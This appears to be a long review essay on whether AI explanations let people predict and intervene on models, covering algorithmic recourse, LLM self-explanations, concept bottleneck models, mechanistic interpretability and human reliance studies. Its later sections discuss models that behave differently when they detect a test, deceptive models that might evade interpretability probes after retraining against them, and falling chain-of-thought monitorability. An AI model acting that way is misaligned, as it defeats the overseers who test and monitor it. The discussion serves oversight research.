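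A counterfactual explanation lets a person predict with certainty how the model will treat one altered input, but only guess how it will treat others. Whether the explanation also supports intervention depends on what the person can change.

### Changing the form and changing the world

The applicant has to actually earn a higher salary, and doing so will affect other things about her. In Karimi and colleagues' example, people save 30% of their salary, so her balance rises by 30% of any raise. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point to her score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points through her savings. She needs 25,000 more points, so a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000, to $85,000, is enough.

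| What changes | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | Rejected |
| A tester enters a salary of 85,000 | 85,000 | 25,000 | 210,000 | Rejected |
| The applicant earns 85,000 and saves as usual | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| A tester enters a salary of 100,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | Approved |

The tester who enters 85,000 learns something true about the model, but would be wrong to tell the applicant that a salary of 85,000 won't get her the loan. If the applicant follows the counterfactual explanation, she will seek a pay rise two and a half times as large as she needs.

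In other cases, people who follow the explanation may not get the result. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that learns from a counterfactual explanation that its rice would do better at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy up 100 metres also makes it about 1°C colder, so the predicted yield may not change.

Algorithmic recourse is the process of reversing an unfavourable decision. "Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proposes searching for the set of actions that would change the decision with the least effort, using a causal model to work out the side effects. In a test on German credit data, the older method's recommendation for a 32-year-old man was in effect to wait six years, because the nearest acceptable applicant was 38. The proposed method's recommendation was to apply a year later for a loan $800 smaller. For 50 rejected people,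 the actions from older methods required on average 39% more effort than those from the proposed method with one type of model and 65% more with another.

Those percentages depend on how Karimi and colleagues measured the effort each action takes, and on the linear causal equations they fitted to the data. The loan advice depends just as much on its assumptions. If the applicant spends her rise instead of saving part of it, she will earn 85,000, score 210,000 and be rejected again. The advice also assumes that the bank will still use the same model when she reapplies.

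A person can change some things directly, such as her bank balance. Other things, such as her credit score, change only when something else does, and she cannot change things such as her race. An explanation that names her credit score is of no use to her until she also learns what changes the score.

In *Position*, Karimi goes further and argues that having the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for explaining AI. Sufficiency is nearly true by definition, since he counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it agrees with the true causal model. His argument is more helpful where, like Baron, he separates questions about the AI model from questions about the world. A bank's engineers can find out how the model responds to a salary by running it. But they may not know how much of a pay rise the applicant would save, and they can't learn this from an explanation method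 that examines only the model. If she borrows 5,000 from her family, she will get the bank loan, but she may be no more likely to repay it.

### A language model's own reasons

A large language model can explain an answer in words, either by writing out its reasoning beforehand (a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards. These explanations are easy to generate and read, but a convincing one may have little to do with what produced the answer. Researchers usually cannot check this directly, because they do not know what produced the answer.

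Researchers can test an explanation by checking whether it helps people predict the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person tries to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which explanations help people predict outputs for altered inputs, so the counterfactual test is the one that bears on intervention.

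*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped two AI judges predict its answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. For example, a model might answer whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a judge would then predict its answer about a sports car. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weaker judge's accuracy rose on average by about 0.30 with chains of thought and 0.32 with justifications written after the answer. The stronger judge gained only about 0.15 and 0.16. People who took the same kind of test also did better with explanations.

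The gains may look larger than they were. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 0.405 on one type of question, less than expected from a coin toss. Judges could decline to infer an answer, so explanations may have helped partly by making them more willing to guess. The models tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, were well behind the leading models of 2026.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged cases described by a list of features, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They did this with and without the explanation, for 7,000 pairs of cases. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of possible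 improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, depending on the model that gave the explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas (6%) and highest for diabetes cases (42.8%).

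Part of this benefit would come from any sensible explanation. To find out how much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's reasons with those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model's own reasons therefore seem to contain some information that another model's reasons lack, but roughly nine tenths of their predictive value is available from an unrelated model given only the question and the answer.

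Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to carry straight on again. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not be good enough where a single failure would be serious.

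These tests used short lists of features, so a model could do well by naming the one that mattered. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd responses to ordinary users' requests. An AI agent picked out the odd behaviour, guessed at its causes and tested the guesses by editing the request and collecting 30 new responses. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent replaced the parameter names "max" and "min", which suggested a different range, with "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

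Karvonen and colleagues then showed another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the first model's behaviour. Tools that read the first model's internal activity did not help with these predictions. Training models to explain their own behaviour in words had mixed results.

The reasons a model gives may help less with odd behaviour of this kind than with Mayne and colleagues' lists of features. A model that weighs a patient's age may well mention age, but one misled by parameter names may be unable to report that. Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar contrast from Hase and Potts, whose method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. How much the reasons help also seems to depend on who reads them. Hong and Roth's stronger judge gained only half as much as the weaker one, and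 Mayne and colleagues did not use the most capable models available as predictors. Readers may learn less from a model's reasons the better they already know the model.

Stated reasons can also help people intervene by suggesting what to change in a request. A programmer who is told that the parameter names caused the error can rename them and ask again. She doesn't need to trust the explanation, because she can test it with the new response. But she has corrected only her own case, like a radiologist who overrides one output.

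Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models became much better at this, even for kinds of request not included in the training. A yes-or-no answer supports prediction but doesn't explain the behaviour, and the user still has to think of the edit herself.

Overseers of AI agents often cannot rerun a case, because the agent has already acted. They can only read its reasoning and try to anticipate what it will do next. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning it was harder to tell from the written reasoning what the model was doing. An overseer who relies on that reasoning will have less warning of when to step in.

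## Do methods that work on a model's internals support both?

An overseer who cannot rely on a model's written reasoning may want to examine the network that produces it. Some researchers build networks whose intermediate steps have familiar names, so that a user can correct a wrong step. Others try to discover what the parts of an ordinary trained network do. Both approaches let a person change something inside the network and observe the result, so they look more promising for intervention than explanations of single decisions do.

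### Networks with named concepts

Radiologists grade arthritis in a knee by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that work in the same two steps. One part, g, turns the x-ray x into a score for each named concept, and another part, f, computes the grade from those scores alone:

scores = g(x), grade = f(scores)

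Suppose f is the sum 0.2 + 0.8 × (bone spur) + 1.5 × (narrowing), and an x-ray scores 0.9 for bone spur and 0.4 for narrowing. The grade is then 0.2 + 0.72 + 0.6 = 1.52. If the radiologist sees that the spur is a flaw in the image, she can set its score to 0, and the grade falls to 0.8. She can make this change and calculate the new grade beforehand, so she has both the power to intervene and knowledge of effects.

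Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. People had to label the concepts as well as the answers in the training data. In the "independent" version, f learned from these true concept labels. In the "sequential" version it learned from the scores that g produced. In the "joint" version both parts learned together, to minimise

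task error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts count.

| Model | X-rays: typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Basing predictions on concepts therefore reduced accuracy somewhat on the birds but not on the x-rays. When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten concepts on each x-ray, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after the researchers corrected several groups of attributes.

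Koh and colleagues took the corrections in these tests from the dataset's true values, not from radiologists or birdwatchers, and they call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. The bird models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong, or three to four out of 112. A birdwatcher who re-entered all 112 with a 5% error rate would replace those three or four errors with five or six of her own. To improve the output, she has to know which scores to check, so she needs some ability to predict where the model errs to intervene well.

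Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) try to supply this knowledge in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They approximate f with a readable tree-based model and use it to pick the concepts most worth correcting in each case. This significantly improved performance on four datasets when only a few corrections were possible.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes two ways to change a concept: correcting its predicted value, and editing the input so that the concept appears or disappears. A radiologist who sets the spur score to 0 learns how f responds. Erasing the spur from the image also tests g. If the score stays high, g must be responding to something else, and the name "bone spur" is misleading.

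The simple sum in the example makes prediction easy, but Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for f on the x-rays. When they replaced it with a single linear layer, which amounts to a sum of this kind, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. A radiologist could predict the linear model's response more easily, but her interventions would improve the model less.

Concepts did make the bird models more robust to a change of background. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and placed each species on its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the concept models 48% to 50%. The concept models still made many errors, but their advantage fits the idea that people can form better expectations about new cases if they know what a model responds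 to. Koh and colleagues warn that the advantage might not hold for other concepts or other changes.

### Information that bypasses the concepts

f can use the exact value of a concept score in ways the concept's name does not reveal. Suppose that g, after joint training, gives a bone spur 0.81 on x-rays from one hospital and 0.84 on those from another, where patients tend to be sicker. The radiologist reads both scores as "spur present", but f has learned to give a higher grade for 0.84. Researchers call this leakage. If she confirms the spur by setting the score to 1, she erases this signal and gives f a value it may never have received in training. The grade may then become less accurate even though she was right about the spur.

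Koh and colleagues trained a joint model that behaved like this. They set λ to only 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight in training, and the model's error rose slightly when they replaced its concept scores with the true concepts. They say the scores were poorly aligned with the concepts. Leakage could explain this, but they did not test for it.

The independent model avoided this problem because it learned f from true concepts, so corrections gave f the kind of input it had trained on. On the x-rays, it did best when all ten concepts were correct, but slightly worse than the others without any corrections. A hospital might choose the independent version if it expects its radiologists to correct the model, and another version if it expects them to be too busy.

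Developers face a similar choice when their list of concepts is incomplete. They could add a direct connection from the x-ray to the grade, which might make the model more accurate. But a radiologist who deleted the spur concept could no longer be sure that the spur had stopped affecting the grade, because it might still do so through the direct connection.

### Concepts in ordinary networks

To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, then retrain the network so that those units match the concept labels. It takes less work to leave the network unchanged and train a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts a concept from the network's internal activity. On the birds, probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, about three times as many as the bottleneck models did. Koh and colleagues add that even an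 accurate probe would not let a user correct the concept, because nobody knows how to change the activity so that only this concept changes.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses words instead of scores. A text classifier assigns each image to a class based on a caption, which the user can edit. Adding one typical concept of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each dataset. On photographs of flowers, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%.

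This shows that the output responds to the caption as hoped. But to add a concept from the correct class, someone must already know the class, and a gardener who knows that a flower is a foxglove doesn't need to correct the caption. Even with this help, the model misclassified 27% of the flowers.

### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained network as it is and try to work out what its parts do and how they work together. They form a hypothesis about a part, then change that part and see whether the network behaves as they predicted.

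Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that a certain group of units holds a + b, to which the network later adds c. She runs it on (1, 2, 3) and gets 6, then on (4, 5, 6) and gets 15. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3) again but overwrites these units with their values from the second run. If she is right, the units held 4 + 5 = 9 in the second run, so the output will now be 9 + 3 = 12. Overwriting units with their values from another run is called an interchange intervention.

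An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the units held b + c, the result would be 1 + 11 = 12, and if they held a + c, it would be 2 + 10 = 12. The test cannot distinguish these cases because each number in the second run is exactly 3 larger than in the first. If she uses (4, 5, 10) for the second run, the results differ:

| What the units hold | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 10) |
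|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| The full sum | 15 | 19 |
| A copy of a + b that nothing later uses | 6 | 6 |

If the predictions hold for many varied pairs of inputs, the two-step sum is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a step in the sum has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

A probe could read a + b perfectly from the unused copy in the last row, although changing that copy does nothing. Inputs and outputs alone could never reveal the order of addition either, because the output is the same for every order. This is true even for someone who can run the model at will, which is all that trust requires according to Shen's *Trust in AI*.

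Shen could reply that a person who only wants correct sums does not need to know the order, which is true as long as the network always adds correctly. But suppose the units that hold a + b cannot go above 100. The network will then get 60 + 50 + 1 wrong and 1 + 50 + 60 right. Someone who knows how the network works can predict this before anyone tries large numbers, and an engineer will know which units to enlarge.

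### What makes such an explanation a good one

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four criteria for such explanations. They must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to real things inside it, trace the causes step by step to the output, and be falsifiable. They should also match what happens inside the network at each stage. If a network computes a + b + c by adding a and b first, an explanation that says it adds b and c first would predict every sum correctly but fail this standard.

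Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Harding for claiming that a pattern of activity represents something:

- **Information.** The activity correlates with the property well enough for a probe to read it.
- **Use.** If someone removes the information, the network does its task worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** If someone copies the information into another run, the network becomes more likely to treat that input as having the property.

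The unused copy of a + b meets only the information condition. Testing the other two conditions requires an intervention, so on this account nobody can establish what a part of a network represents just by observing it. This supports the third premise of the argument for the two requirements, that people have to know what makes the difference to an output.

Two explanations can both be causal and falsifiable and still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that studied the same task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that both appeared valid but were inconsistent. The swap from (4, 5, 6) shows one way this can happen, since three different hypotheses would all have passed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend preferring explanations that are simple, succeed on new data and would be hard to adjust if the evidence went against them.

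### The case for studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability can provide both prediction and control. They object that methods such as LIME answer narrow questions about particular cases and leave people unable to predict what a system will do in new ones. They want researchers to study a network as biologists study an organism, by identifying its working parts, experimenting on them and combining the results. Experts who know how the parts work together could then predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations and make precise changes to it.

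Their main example is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters (the numbers set during training). The researchers generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, grouped neurons that responded to similar features, and traced the connections back to the input. To rule out that the neurons detected particular curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. Finally, one of them built a curve detector by setting the parameters by hand according to their description, and it responded to images much as the original did.

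The hand-built copy is strong evidence for the description, because a wrong description would probably not have produced a working detector. It does not show that anyone could use the description to change how the classifier labels photographs. Detecting curves is an early step towards many labels. Kästner and Crook rely on other research for their claim about control.

Kästner and Crook also discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made this mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook say that no one could have foreseen the mistake from ordinary reliability tests. A tester who happened to label an apple would have found it without looking inside the model, but knowing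 about the neurons gives her a reason to try. Feature attributions were useful in the same way for the newsgroup classifier.

Kästner and Crook admit that such research takes so much time, money and skill that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They argue that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are not too many to study, because researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network. They also expect findings about one model to carry over to similar models. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that the method works on a whole language model.

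They also argue that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. If so, a patient does not have to understand a diagnostic system's circuits herself. But if she trusts the system only because she believes somebody understands them, her trust is unwarranted when nobody does.

### Finding information and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact shows where to change it. They located facts by disturbing the model's internal activity and restoring one part at a time to see which part brought back the right answer. They then edited the model at different layers to change the fact. Knowing where the fact appeared to be stored did not tell them which layer was best to edit. This may be because an edit can change the answer at many points between the stored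 fact and the output.

Steering is a way to change a model's behaviour without editing its parameters. Researchers strengthen or weaken some pattern in its activity while it runs. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares this to zapping a precise part of someone's brain. (Dario Amodei is the head of Anthropic.)

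But a user can also get a model to talk about a bridge by asking it to. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering with simple alternatives in a benchmark called AxBench. Asking for a concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples, both worked better than steering. Steering may still be useful when a model does not follow its instructions, but evidence that it has an effect does not show that it is the best way to intervene.

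Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked whether people could use knowledge of a model's internals to correct its dangerous mistakes. Doctors had judged 144 of their 400 medical cases hazardous and 256 harmless. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its internal activity did far better. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time.

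Basu and colleagues then tried to use such internal information to correct the missed hazards. They also tested Steerling-8B, a language model with a bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts, on the cases a doctor had written.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: turn off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: turn off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
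| Qwen: fix the top 20 hazard features at a typical level for detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift activity towards that of detected hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: the same at layer 23, with a stronger shift | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Turning off hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than turning off random ones. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the model's concept scores were below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contributed almost nothing to its output. Users can read and edit thousands of named concepts, but most of the information that determines the output doesn't pass through them.

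The features in the third row came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many patterns, each meant to match one concept. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but intervening on the top 20 changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. In Harding's terms, the features carried information about hazards, but the experiment provided no evidence that the model used them.

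The shift at layer 23 worked best but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues did not finish comparing it with a shift in a random direction at the same strength. At half the strength, a random shift corrected 3 missed hazards but made the model miss 9 it had previously detected, so the direction they had found probably mattered.

They describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. That figure is hard to interpret because it subtracts the share of hazards the model detected from a different kind of measure, the probe's success at ranking hazards above harmless cases. The probe may also have had an easy task. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases written by a doctor, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A probe that recognised only a case's source would rank about 83% of pairs correctly, counting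 ties as half. It would be relying on something that merely accompanied the hazards, like the nurse who thought that the hospital's model flagged scans from ward A.

The model may also have missed fewer hazards than the 79 in the table. Basu and colleagues searched its answers for keywords, and report that a better search raised the measured detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%, which would mean it missed only about 39. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore have been changes of wording. The two columns also leave out the harmless cases, so a change that made the model call every case an emergency would get a perfect score in both.

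The study shows that finding thousands of internal features associated with an error may not give people a way to correct it. It does not establish how much the model "knows". Both models are small, and Basu and colleagues did not test retraining, which they think may work better.

They also suggest using the probe to flag cases for a person to review. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. Among 200 patient messages of which 12 are hazardous, as in their real-world sample, it would flag about 30, including 11 of the 12 hazards. A nurse could read those 30 and call the patients who need help. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) judge interpretability by the actions it makes possible. By that standard, such a probe could be valuable even though it corrects nothing inside the model. It would support prediction,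 and the nurse would intervene on the output.

### Whether anyone can foresee what a complex agent will do

Some critics doubt that studying internals will help much even with prediction. An agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its network, and in a complex system a tiny difference at the start can lead to very different behaviour later. For some systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them. Biologists know a great deal about many species but often cannot predict how one will affect a new habitat. If AI agents are like this, a complete description of the network would not be enough to predict what an agent will do in an untested setting.

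Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this. They point out that people usually deal with a system that combines a model with tools and other software. An explanation of the model alone may not account for what the system does, especially if several agents interact.

People who use an AI system because it outperforms them also can't be expected to predict its every action. Anyone who could foresee each move of a strong chess program could play as well as it does. But a beginner who can't foresee any of its moves can still be sure that she will lose. Trust requires this coarser prediction, since people trust a system to keep a particular contract. A company that lets an agent manage its files needs to know whether the agent will delete the backups, not which file it will open next.

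Internal methods could help with coarse predictions that ordinary tests cannot supply. Suppose researchers find a part of a model that holds one value when the model detects a test and another when it does not. They could swap in the second value during a test, as the researcher swapped in the 9. If the model then breaks a rule that it otherwise keeps in tests, they have reason to expect it to break the rule in real use too. This avoids the earlier difficulty of having to guess which signs of a test the model responds to. It works only if the model uses the value they found, and the hazard features show that it might not.

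The critics can reply that a coarse prediction may also fail in new settings. A tendency to deceive might involve many parts of the network and appear only in conditions that nobody has tested. This is a good reason not to treat such predictions as guarantees, but most sciences do without guarantees. The strength of this objection depends on whether networks contain patterns simple enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that they do the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They describe it as a conjecture, and say that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. The curve circuit supports the principle for one part of an image classifier, since Olah and colleagues could describe 50,000 parameters in a few sentences, but it is much weaker evidence about agents.

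### Looking inside a model for deception

A deceptive model could give reassuring answers to any question its testers asked. Amodei compares testing for deception from the outside to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He hopes that interpretability will become an "MRI for AI" that reliably diagnoses problems in advanced models, and gives 2027 as Anthropic's target for detecting most of them. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the teams that used the tools would have failed without them.

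However, anyone who rejects behavioural tests because they cannot rule out deception should hold interpretability to the same standard. Networks store many concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons, and the tools for separating them are imperfect. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% at most. Even if they found 99% of a billion concepts, ten million would remain, and deception might depend on some of those. A method that detects deception in models trained to deceive may also fail on a new model that deceives in some other way.

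Interpretability could still add useful evidence. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 out of 100 deceptive models and an internal probe misses 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together will miss only 6. But if the probe misses every model that the tests miss, the two together will still miss 20, and the probe will have added nothing. Developers could cause this by retraining a model until the probe stops flagging it, which might only teach the model to deceive in a way that the probe cannot detect.

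A second method also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5 in 100 honest models, and their mistakes are again unrelated, together they will flag nearly 10. Someone then has to decide which alarms to take seriously. Developers can respond to an alarm by investigating further or deciding not to release the model, even if they don't know how to remove deception from it.

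## What happens to people's reliance when they are given explanations or control?

A probe that flags hazardous messages protects patients only if the nurse acts on the correct flags and dismisses the wrong ones. Researchers study how people use an AI system's advice by giving it to several groups, varying what else each group sees or can do, and comparing the results. They may measure stated trust, reliance or joint performance (how often people's final decisions are right). Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

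One measure can change without the others changing. Suppose a person and a system each choose between two answers, and they disagree on 100 cases, with each right in 50. If she used to follow the system in 20 of these cases and now follows it in 80, her reliance has quadrupled. But unless she can tell when the system is right, she will still get about 50 right.

### How people respond to accuracy

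In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made each prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. After 20 cases, they learned their own score and the model's, then judged 20 more.

In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, Yin and colleagues told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on other daters, and told the rest nothing. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. Before people learned the scores, those who had heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the others and reported more trust. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching at that stage, but only 1.4% afterwards. Paying people ten cents for every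 right answer made no detectable difference.

The extra trust was reasonable because the stated accuracies were true. Yin and colleagues had trained four models with these accuracies, and all four made identical predictions on the 40 cases. But most participants still relied on the model too little. Only 3.4% matched or beat its score in the first 20 cases, so everyone else would have scored higher by copying it. According to Buijsman, even people told the model was 95% accurate agreed with it only 81% of the time, compared with 75% for those told it was 60% accurate.

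In another of the experiments, 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. All then saw the same predictions for the next 20. People who had seen the model do well in the first half followed it more in the second and said they trusted it more. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, at least part of this trust was warranted, since it changed with the model's performance. But 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer of 20 cases right about one time in five, and its users may then distrust it because of bad luck.

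People also need to know how to use an accuracy figure. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) explained such figures with familiar analogies. The analogies helped people understand the figures but did not necessarily improve their reliance on the AI or their joint performance with it.

More accurate advice can lead to worse decisions. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse, spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks than those with a 75% accurate one. More experienced recruiters tended to think for themselves, so they did better than less experienced ones when using the weaker system but worse when using the stronger one.

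For example, suppose a careful recruiter uses the weaker system on 100 candidates, corrects 12 of its 25 errors and spoils none of its right answers. She gets 87 right. If the stronger system makes her stop checking, she gets only the 85 that it gets right. This result depends on her finding errors without creating new ones, and the experienced recruiters' results with the stronger system suggest that people often can't do that. Dell'Acqua's finding therefore does not show that hospitals or employers should prefer weaker systems.

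### An accurate system that gave inaccurate advice

Buijsman also cites *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that people make poor use of accurate advice. He reports that people were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with a system that was 86% accurate. The percentages are correct, but the advice people received was much less accurate than 86%.

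Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a classifier's advice. For half of them, LIME also highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but for the experiment the researchers deliberately picked eight reviews it had judged correctly and eight it had judged incorrectly.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlights |
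|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Buijsman attributes the result to people keeping their own answer in 72% of disagreements. This was sensible, because following the advice every time would have given them 50% accuracy, though it would have been a serious mistake if the advice had been 86% accurate. However, they could not tell good advice from bad. Without highlights, they switched about as often when the classifier was wrong as when it was right.

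The highlights helped a little. People who saw them accepted correct advice more often, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and did not accept significantly more wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by 2.45 percentage points after advice, while accuracy in the group without highlights fell by 1.56 points, a significant difference. But the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly, and the group with highlights had started slightly lower.

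The highlights seem to have changed what people did, but the trust they reported in the classifier barely differed between the groups. Within the groups, people who trusted it more accepted more of both its correct and its wrong advice. Raising everyone's trust would therefore probably have reduced underreliance but increased overreliance.

Hotel reviews are also a hard test for explanations, because people do little better than chance at spotting fakes and so have little knowledge to check a highlighted word against. The dermatologist had more relevant knowledge when she kept her own diagnosis because a system had responded to parts of the image far from the lesion.

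The evidence from other tasks is mixed too. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies that tested feature attributions for single outputs. The attributions improved appropriate reliance in two of them, worsened it in two and had no effect in the fifth. One of these studies also tested counterfactual explanations and found no effect.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from relying on AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell when to rely on it. It applies this distinction to an earlier experiment with hotel reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which some people saw the classifier's accuracy and others saw a heatmap of influential words. Both groups lost about the same amount from their overall level of reliance, but the people who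 saw the accuracy were better at telling when to rely on the classifier.

One accuracy figure for all reviews cannot show which outputs are wrong, but someone who knows that a classifier is usually right can still follow it when she is unsure and keep her own answer when she is confident. The heatmap gave people information about each review but did not show how often the classifier was right.

### Explanations and stated trust

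Many researchers have assumed that explanations raise trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, survey the experiments and call the results mixed. They point out that an explanation can help people recognise correct outputs or incorrect ones, and that XAI researchers have emphasised recognising correct ones. An explanation that does both may leave average trust unchanged. For example, if it raises trust by two points on 50 correct outputs and lowers it by two points on 50 incorrect ones, a questionnaire about the system as a whole may show no change.

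Visser and colleagues propose measuring trust and distrust separately. A doctor may expect a system to help her and still watch for signs that it is wrong. On a single scale from distrust to trust, she might get the same middle score as a colleague who has no view of the system.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). On average, differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the differences in trust (the square of the correlation).

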